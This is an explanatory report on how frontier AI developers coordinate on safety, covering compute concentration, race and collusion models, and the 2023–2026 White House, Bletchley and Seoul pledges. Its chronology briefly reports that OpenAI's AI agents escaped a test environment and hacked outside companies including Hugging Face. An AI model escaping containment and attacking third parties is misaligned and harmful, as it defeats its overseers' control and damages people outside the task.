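# Safety coordination among frontier AI developers, 2023–2026

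## Why a small number of AI developers might coordinate on safety

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They coordinate on safety when, despite competing, they try to make AI less dangerous through some understanding with one another. Companies that independently adopt similar safety measures are not coordinating. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and people who study or run them disagree about whether this makes agreement easier or harder.

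### The companies, and why there are few

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading developers used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, measures it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Developer | What it is | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
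| OpenAI | Maker of ChatGPT, led by Sam Altman | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's frontier AI division, chaired by Demis Hassabis | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | Maker of Claude, led by Dario Amodei | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | AI division of Meta, the owner of Facebook | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | Formerly xAI, headed by Elon Musk | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

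Cost keeps most other companies from developing frontier models. The computing power used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count, and the largest known AI data center cost about $35 billion. OpenAI alone has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explains that training a model is very expensive but serving one more user is cheap, so the average cost falls as the number of users rises, which gives the biggest companies an advantage that newcomers struggle to match. Data and skilled researchers are also scarce. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) adds that customers gravitate to a single interface that does everything, so a small company with an excellent specialised model may still fail to find users.

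Vipra and Korinek saw a tendency in frontier AI towards natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve most cheaply. No monopoly has formed so far. Five well-funded developers are few enough to negotiate as a group, but they still compete with each other.

### How small numbers could help

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) notes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all called AI a huge and imminent risk. She asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if the four of them talked and decided on one.

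A more careful version starts from what each company stands to gain. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated safety as a collective action problem: every company would be better off if all took care, yet each expects to gain by cutting corners. In their two-company game, taking care pays for a company when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

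Here p is the probability that the rival takes care. The company's payoff is a if both companies take care, b if only it does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Under the inequality, five factors favour cooperation: high trust (high p), a large shared gain (high a), a small loss from being careful alone (high b), a small gain from cutting corners while the rival is careful (low c), and a bad outcome for everyone if neither company takes care (low d).

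The number of companies is not one of the five variables, so a small number can help only by changing one of them. To illustrate with invented figures, let a be 10, b 0, c 7 and d 4, so that taking care is worthwhile if p is above 57%. Suppose also that each rival independently keeps a pact with probability 90%, and that a single breach ends the pact. The chance that every rival keeps it is 66% with four rivals, which is enough to make care worthwhile, but only 14% with nineteen. This arithmetic is behind the claim that fewer parties can strike a bargain more easily.

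Monitoring, which affects trust, is also easier when there are few developers. Outsiders can follow five companies closely, as Epoch AI does using power disclosures, financial filings and analysis of data centers. But its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million chips, and outsiders can learn little from chip counts about how carefully a company tests its models. For that reason, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside a developer. Staffing such teams is feasible at five developers but would be much harder at fifty.

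A company gains less from breaking an agreement when it must keep dealing with the same few counterparts. The leading developers do deal with one another. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relayed a Bloomberg report in which OpenAI's head of global affairs described several weeks of joint safety work. Askell and colleagues added a caveat that looks more important now than it did in 2019. If AI advances very fast, competition starts to resemble a single round, and the threat of later retaliation loses its force.

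When there are fewer developers, each also bears more of the industry's losses from a disaster. If an accident drives away customers and brings harsh regulation on the whole industry, one of five equal companies bears a fifth of the loss, while one of fifty bears a fiftieth. In the invented example, cutting d from 4 to 1 lowers the necessary trust from 57% to 25%. Vipra and Korinek likewise thought that concentration might lead producers to take more account of the risks they create. However, this applies only to losses within the industry. Developers don't bear the harm to the public unless a court or a government makes them pay for it, and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

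### How small numbers could hurt

The same inequality also gives grounds for pessimism. Askell and colleagues observed that the problem is worse when the front-runners are close, since a small gain in speed can decide who leads. If c rises from 7 to 9 in the example, the necessary trust rises to 80%, which the group of five no longer reaches. If c is 10 or more, no degree of trust is enough. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied that term to the developers in 2026. The likely result is a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety effort because it expects to lose ground otherwise.

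Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", in a passage reposted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He put their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. The number of developers that would have to coordinate therefore depends on how far behind a developer can be and still count. Grace concedes that China's leader would have to be part of any pause, but treats this as one more phone call. Amodei is less relaxed, and argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

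Having few developers also means that few people can catch a developer's mistakes. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case, a merger of all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work) into one project. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but it would also leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice. It would also remove any race to the top, in which one developer's better safety practice pushes rivals to match it. Forethought leaned against centralising, though with much uncertainty. Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that scientists can already reach the frontier only with the permission of a few individuals at a few private companies, and that this harms both safety and innovation.

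A small group of companies may also find it easy to agree on the wrong things, such as rules that burden newcomers, which they have a common interest in. Vipra and Korinek listed regulatory capture, where an industry bends its regulators to its own ends, among the dangers of concentration. When the heads of the leading developers endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that the call was otherwise "just another bid for regulatory capture", in a post quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

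*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a developer cannot credibly commit to maintaining its standards without outside enforcement. This problem applies even to sincere companies, and limiting an agreement to a few signatories does not solve it.

### Four grades of coordination

Coordination ranges from arrangements that require almost no sacrifice from a company to ones that could make it lose the lead. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists six forms, from swapping incident reports to pausing together. Sorting them into four grades by how much each developer gives up is simpler.

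- Parallel promises: several companies make a pledge at once and each carries it out alone. In September 2026 six companies signed a one-page White House accord on controls and auditing.
- Shared information: companies tell one another what they have learned. One developer might warn the others of a trick that defeats its safeguards.
- Common procedures: companies test or report in the same way. Two developers might run an identical test for help with bioweapons and apply the same pass mark.
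- Mutual restraint: each developer gives up speed or a release because the others do the same. Under the scheme Felstead describes, a company whose model fails a safety threshold notifies its competitors, and all of them pause.

Parallel promises count as coordination only if the companies signed because the others did, which is seldom clear from the text of a pledge. Most people who hope that a few leading developers could stop a race are thinking of mutual restraint. It is also the hardest kind of coordination to arrange lawfully, since a court might treat a joint pause as an agreement among competitors to restrict output.

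### The counterfactual problem

Five developers might start testing for the same danger in the same year without speaking to each other. A law may require the tests, large customers may ask for them, one company may copy another, or each may fear the same scandal. To attribute the testing to coordination, one has to judge what each developer would have done without any understanding between them.

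Other industries show that alternatives to coordination can do much to promote safety. Drug makers also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues say this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure have made safety failures expensive for the company responsible.

When developers adopt similar safety practices, it can be hard to tell whether they agreed to do so or imitated each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few recruits had done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" took more interest in the practice. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and his strategy depends on this "race to the top", but he gives no figures for this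 effect. If his account is right, developers can converge on better practices without any agreement between them.

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, without conditions. Within days, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 29 September both companies signed the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluators. These dates are consistent with imitation, government pressure, a wish to head off legislation, or a private understanding.

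Even if an agreement among developers were proven, that would not show that their small number made it possible. Fifteen companies, including Adobe and IBM, had signed the White House commitments by September 2023, so promises of that kind evidently do not require a small group.

### Chronology, 2023–2026

Most of the pledges below are voluntary commitments, meaning public pledges with no legal penalty of their own for breaking them.

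- July 2023: Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make safety commitments to the White House. Eight more join on 12 September, as Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) records.
- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies make safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul.
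- 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate each other's publicly released models.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face.
- July 2026: In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.
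- 4 August 2026: Leading developers accept a voluntary framework for government review of their models, which the administration does not plan to publish, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree in public the same day.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House accord, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes as formalising self-regulation.
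- 30 November 2026: Amodei reveals that Anthropic has delayed training its next model, a step reported by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal race models show which choice gives a developer the highest payoff under stated assumptions, but they cannot show whether real companies face those payoffs.

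Documents show what a company promised. The most detailed are safety frameworks, published policies that name the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards it will then apply. Some contain a competitor-contingent clause, which changes what the developer must do depending on what its rivals do. Such a clause is good evidence that a company ties its caution to that of others, though it may permit less caution as well as more. Compliance scores measure how well a company's conduct matches its promises, but a company can earn a high score for any of the reasons just described, including self-interest.

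The Frontier Model Forum's output and the tests that rivals run on each other's models are closer to direct evidence that companies cooperated, at least where the work needs the other company's consent. It is harder to tell how much risk the cooperation removed.

Researchers can look for evidence of a race by comparing release dates with system cards, the documents in which developers report a new model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The comparison can reveal whether a company tested less when a rival was about to launch, though a single case proves little because a company may hurry for other reasons. Legal analysis can identify agreements that a court might strike down, but it cannot show whether a company that cites antitrust law would have signed if the law had been clear.

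The attempts to slow development in 2026 are the hardest test of coordination, because a developer that slows down loses time to its competitors. Anthropic's training delay set it back at least six weeks, and the leading developers are a few months apart. Anthropic acted alone, and its delay would have counted as mutual restraint only if another developer had given up time in return.

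## What race models predict about safety and the number of developers

Race models are mathematical games in which developers trade safety against speed. They are useful because they relate safety levels to things outsiders can try to observe, such as the number of developers, how close the race is and how soon one developer notices what another is doing.

### One race, one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later papers repeatedly use. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference to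 this risk, since the model considers only the first AI.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high without hatred, as when a company would go bankrupt if it came second.

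Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader's choice then depends on how the second team would respond.

1. The leader picks a safety level s. To overtake, the second team has to make up the gap by cutting precautions, which leaves it with a safety level just under s − Δ.
2. If it overtakes, its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is its expected payoff.
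3. If it holds back, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and the second team gets 1 − e, for an expected payoff of s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking therefore pays when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking a challenge, so it sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity (s = Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles safety to 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader chooses full safety.

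The number of teams does not appear in this formula, so adding a third or a tenth team further back changes nothing as long as the gap between the top two stays the same. More teams add danger only because they tend to make that gap smaller. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and some maximum μ, the average gap between first and second is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. On this account, the gap of a few months between the leading American developers matters more than the fact that there are five of them.

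### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk for teams that know less. The maximum capability μ matters here because it sets how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. With μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
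| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The top row shows most clearly why the number of teams matters. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s·e to it. The reduction also adds a risk of ε, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The expected gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). With more teams, each is less likely to be the winner, whose safety level determines the risk, so each takes less care.

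Surprisingly, risk rises as teams learn more about where they stand in the race. Teams that don't know their position choose a level of safety suited to an average race, whereas two teams that know they are neck and neck both cut safety deeply. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from true information.

More information and more teams don't always raise the risk. When skill (μ) and enmity (e) both matter little, the risk can be lower if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, it is 67% in the first case and 78% in the second. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers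 the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%.

A shortcut is also less tempting if luck decides much of the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, one of which accepts a safety level of 0.85 to gain speed while the other pauses. If they start even, this raises the racing country's chance of winning from 50% to 73% when technological uncertainty is low (0.15 in the model's units), but only to 56% when uncertainty is four times as high. People who expect more computing power to reliably produce more capability therefore have more reason to worry about corner-cutting than people who expect surprises.

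The main weakness of Armstrong and colleagues' model is that each team chooses only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, classes it as a static game. Teams cannot make promises, observe breaches or retaliate, so the model cannot be used to determine whether a small group could enforce an agreement.

### Why repetition favours a small group

Economists have studied how firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) sets out the theory for the European Commission, which wanted to prevent such behaviour. The same algebra applies to restraint that benefits the public.

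Suppose n firms share a gain G equally in every period in which they all show restraint. A firm that cheats takes all of G each period until the others catch it k periods later. Restraint then collapses and the gain disappears. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on the next period relative to the present one.

- Keeping the agreement is worth G/n in every period, which adds up to G/(n(1 − δ)).
- Cheating is worth G for k periods, which adds up to G(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ).

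Restraint holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second, that is, if

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Number of firms | Lowest δ if the others react after 1 period | Lowest δ if they react after 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Small groups need less patience to sustain cooperation, because each member has a larger share to lose and less to take from the others. But slow detection can cancel this advantage. Three firms that take four periods to detect cheating need about as much patience as ten firms that detect it after one.

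If δ depended only on an interest rate of 2% a quarter, it would be about 0.98, high enough for even sixteen firms to sustain restraint if they reacted within a quarter. A belief that the race will soon be over could lower δ. A developer that sees a 20% chance each quarter of somebody winning outright has a δ of about 0.78, which is high enough for a group of three to sustain restraint but slightly too low for a group of five.

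Ivaldi and colleagues discuss several other conditions that make restraint fragile, and frontier AI has most of them. A breakthrough can put one firm so far ahead that its rivals can no longer punish it. Newcomers also weaken the threat of punishment, because they will reduce the gain from restraint whether or not anyone cheats. For two firms that react after one period, a 50% chance of a competing entrant each period raises the δ needed to sustain restraint from 0.50 to 0.67, the same increase a permanent third firm would cause.

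Unequal shares also make cooperation harder to sustain, because the smallest member has the most to gain by cheating and needs a δ of at least 1 minus its share. If the five leading developers split the gain in proportion to Epoch AI's chip estimates, SpaceXAI would get about 10% and need a δ of 0.90, compared with 0.80 in an equal split.

The most doubtful assumption is that a developer that cheats captures the whole market. A developer that skips a month of testing might win some customers, but is unlikely to win all of them. If cheating only doubled a developer's share, the condition would become δ^k ≥ 1/2, regardless of the number of developers. So this argument for having few developers holds only where one that cheats can take business from all its rivals at once. That is plausible if the first developer to reach some level of capability gets a commanding lead, but much less so if developers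 are simply competing for subscribers.

### A dilemma or a stag hunt

Askell and colleagues derived their five conditions for cooperation from a game played only once, but they argued that the same conditions help when companies interact repeatedly. Trust is the condition that changes most. When developers move in turn, trust means expecting a rival to be careful if and only if the company itself is careful, rather than just thinking the rival will probably be careful. A company has no strategic reason to restrain itself for a rival that would behave the same way regardless.

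With enough of this responsiveness, a prisoner's dilemma starts to resemble a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do and by defecting if they don't. Cooperation is easier to reach in a stag hunt because the players only have to become confident that the others will cooperate. Both confidence and suspicion can reinforce themselves, so Askell and colleagues see value in being open about intentions and somewhat forgiving, so that one misread action doesn't lead to growing suspicion.

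They acknowledged the limits of this. Real cooperation comes in degrees, and a company may underinvest in safety without meaning to. Its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word, which would leave them unable to retaliate if it hasn't. They also pointed out that being first is not always an advantage, and if it isn't in AI, there may be little racing to prevent.

The heads of two leading developers have described their situation as something like a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Hassabis was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. If both were sincere, neither wants to race against a rival that has stopped.

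### Who suffers when something goes wrong

In one group of models, a careless developer bears the damage itself. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers must complete a number of rounds to win, and in each round they choose whether to take safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down. A developer that skips precautions risks a setback that wipes out its own gains, and the risk grows with the share of rounds in which it skipped them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) treats this as a repeated game between two players, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a similar game to any number of developers. In the 2026 version, a developer makes 1.5 times as much progress in an unsafe round as in a safe one.

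In a simplified case, the incentive to cut corners grows with the number of companies. This case ignores the small payoffs within each round and assumes that n safe companies would tie and split the prize equally. If one company cuts corners throughout while the others stay safe, it wins the whole prize but loses it with probability p. Cutting corners then has a higher expected payoff than staying safe if p is below 1 − 1/n, which is 50% for two companies, 80% for five and 94% for sixteen. If all the others cut corners, a safe company wins nothing, so it does better by cutting corners too at any p below 100%.

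As in the repeated game, 1 − 1/n appears because it is the share of the prize that would otherwise go to rivals. It rises steeply at first and then flattens, from 0.5 with two developers to 0.8 with five and about 0.94 with sixteen.

A product failure or a leak can fairly be described as a private setback, but a catastrophe would also harm others besides the company that caused it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a catastrophe that hits both of two competing firms. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, every moment carries some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows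 at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

Call the danger of racing λ, an average of the risks a firm would meet along the way. The outcome depends on two cutoffs.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. No promise to keep pace with safety research can last, because each firm earns more by racing whatever the other does.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course alone.
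- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is still an equilibrium, but for both firms to race at full speed regardless is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example at 0.9, both firms would prefer joint restraint. But if the leader slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going in the model.

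This partly answers Grace's question of why four chief executives can't simply talk and agree to pause. In the middle band, a conversation could move both firms from racing to restraint, and neither would then want to go back, but in the lowest band it would achieve nothing. Whether talking would help depends on how dangerous the companies believe AI is to their own future profits. Their calculation leaves out harm to the public, though Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms took it into account.

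### What changes when a third or fourth developer joins

Most of the recent models have only two players, so they cannot show how adding a third would change the outcome. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this among its limitations. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the number of companies. In its model, each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them, while arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize.

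A company considering one more month of delay compares the danger this would avoid with what it would lose. With N companies, it accepts the delay only if the month lowers the industry's cumulative hazard (the risk of catastrophe added up over time) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with N because each company counts only 1/N of the danger it creates. The second also grows with N because each company has more rivals to take the prize from. If a single rule bound all the companies, the hurdle would be just r.

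| | Hurdle per month of delay | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 companies racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 companies racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 companies racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3 companies under one rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The dangerous period runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The levels in the table deserve little weight because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that three companies would race at that speed. The direction of the effect is more informative, but it depends on Gan's assumption that, at a given speed, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous however many companies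 it contains. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, the incentive to race for the prize is strongest with three companies and weakens after that. Total risk still rises with each added company, up to five in Gan's calculations, because there are more places for something to go wrong.

In Gan's model, the number of companies also affects how rivals respond when one company slows down a little on its own. With N companies, the rivals slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each company keeps whether it wins or loses. Otherwise they speed up. With two companies the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold is 3 with three companies and 15 with five, so in a field of five, rivals slow down only if the race is close to winner-take-all.

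Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but does not limit speed or change the incentive to race. Audits could still reduce risk by making companies devote more computing to safety, but part of the benefit would be lost. In the model, raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the share devoted to capability research rises from 50% to 75%.

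### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues found in their 2013 model that races become more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are, and a team can respond only by cutting its own safety. Restraint in the repeated game, however, depends on firms knowing whether their rivals have kept their side of a bargain, so that they can punish those that haven't. One inspection may reveal both kinds of information, since an evaluator who confirms that a company is respecting a limit will probably also learn how capable its unreleased models are.

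In a version of the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time, and a firm that cheats keeps whatever lead it builds before its rival reacts. For the same values as before, with a constant risk of 0.9 beyond the safety threshold, their formula implies that restraint is sustainable only if the hidden lead would raise the cheating firm's later profits by less than about 36%. They suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the delay.

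Faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm make one irrevocable decision to stop, and suppose that its rival may be a fanatic who never will. Firms race until disaster strikes if they have little trust in each other's rationality, and almost certainly stop if they have a lot. With moderate trust, either outcome is possible, and faster detection can at first make matters worse, because the sooner a firm would learn that its rival has stopped, the less it loses by waiting for the rival to go first. Stopping at once makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough.

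The argument extends to any number of firms if they all observe every stop instantly and none doubts another's rationality. Each firm then knows that if it stops, the next will too, down to the last one, which has no reason to continue alone. Adding more firms does not in itself break this chain, but one firm that the others cannot observe or do not trust to act rationally is enough to break it.

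### Predictions that the record could contradict

1. Developers test less before a release when the gap between the front-runners is small, and more when one of them has a clear lead. The size of the gap predicts this better than the number of developers does.
2. When another company reaches the frontier, the existing developers become less cautious. The effect is larger when a field of two becomes three than when a field of ten becomes eleven.
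3. Developers keep agreements about things their rivals can check within weeks, such as publishing a document. They avoid or break agreements about things that stay hidden for months, such as the speed of internal research.
4. The developer with the smallest share of the market is the most likely to stay out of an agreement or to leave it first.
5. Developers guard more carefully against accidents that would mainly hurt themselves than against disasters that would hurt everyone.
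6. Serious offers of mutual restraint appear only after developers come to see AI as a danger to their own business, and they disappear if that fear fades.
7. In a field of about five, a developer that slows down alone does not cause its rivals to slow down as well.
8. Joint rules on audits or safety spending do not slow capability research unless they also limit speed, and developers use part of the added safety to move faster.
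9. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models make restraint easier to sustain. *Racing to the Precipice* points the other way wherever the evaluators' findings show competitors that they are nearly level.

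## What developers promised jointly, from the White House in 2023 to the 2026 accord

Between July 2023 and September 2026, leading AI developers made four joint safety pledges, all organized by governments. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI joined all four, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) joined all but the first. The exact wording matters because a developer can hold a rival to a promise only if it is clear what would break the promise and someone would notice the breach.

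### The eight White House commitments

The American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the seven companies that made the first pledge on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability made the same commitments that September. In July 2024 the White House announced a sixteenth signatory, Apple, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

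The White House summarised the eight commitments when the second group signed. Each company promised to:

1. test its systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks;
2. share information about managing risks with the rest of the industry, governments, civil society and academics, including news of attempts to get round safeguards;
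3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from hackers and insiders;
4. help outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks;
6. publish its systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
7. prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

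All of these except the second are parallel promises. A company could watermark its images and guard its weights even if the other fifteen signatories dropped out, but sharing information takes at least two companies. The full text of the July 2023 commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, made this duty a little more concrete by committing each signatory to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. But no company owed any particular rival specific information, so a company could pass on general advice, keep its worst incidents to itself, and still claim to have complied.

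The commitments also covered less than the list suggests, because those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then on the market. A company like Salesforce or Adobe could therefore sign without expecting to have a model that powerful.

The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The administration called them "an important bridge to government action" and was already preparing an executive order, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The commitments were meant to be temporary, which may explain why the companies named nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for a breach.

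### Bletchley and outside testing

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union discussed safety testing with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its DeepMind division, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement, a host's summary of a meeting. It opens by saying that participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together, whereas the companies at the White House had "committed" themselves. The UK Government announced an agreement that governments have a role in seeing that external testing happens, so that companies would no longer be the only judges of their models' safety. Press coverage made the agreement sound firmer. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit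 takeaways* reported that companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had agreed to let Britain test their latest models for national security risks. The article also described the deal as legally non-binding, and China did not join it.

The understanding was between companies and governments and gave developers no duties towards one another, but it could still have helped them coordinate. A government tester that examined every developer's models could assure each company that its rivals faced the same scrutiny, without revealing how advanced the rivals' models were. That would have eased the conflict between verification and secrecy in the race models. However, the governments at Bletchley spoke only of sharing results with other countries, where relevant, and of working towards common standards "in due course".

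### The promise to stop at Seoul

Sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. By February 2025 Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined them. The signatories came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, making this the most international of the four.

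AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments in full. The developers' main commitment was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to explain roughly the following procedure.

1. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and gives specific examples.
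2. It assesses how close each frontier model is to those thresholds, before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
3. It applies safeguards to bring the risk down.
4. It continues to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the thresholds.
5. If no safeguards can achieve this, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

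A company might set its threshold at a model that could guide a person with little training through making a dangerous pathogen. If a model crosses that threshold and users keep finding ways around its filters, the company has to give the model up under the fifth step. This applies even if a rival is about to release something similar, because none of the eight numbered paragraphs makes an exception for what competitors do.

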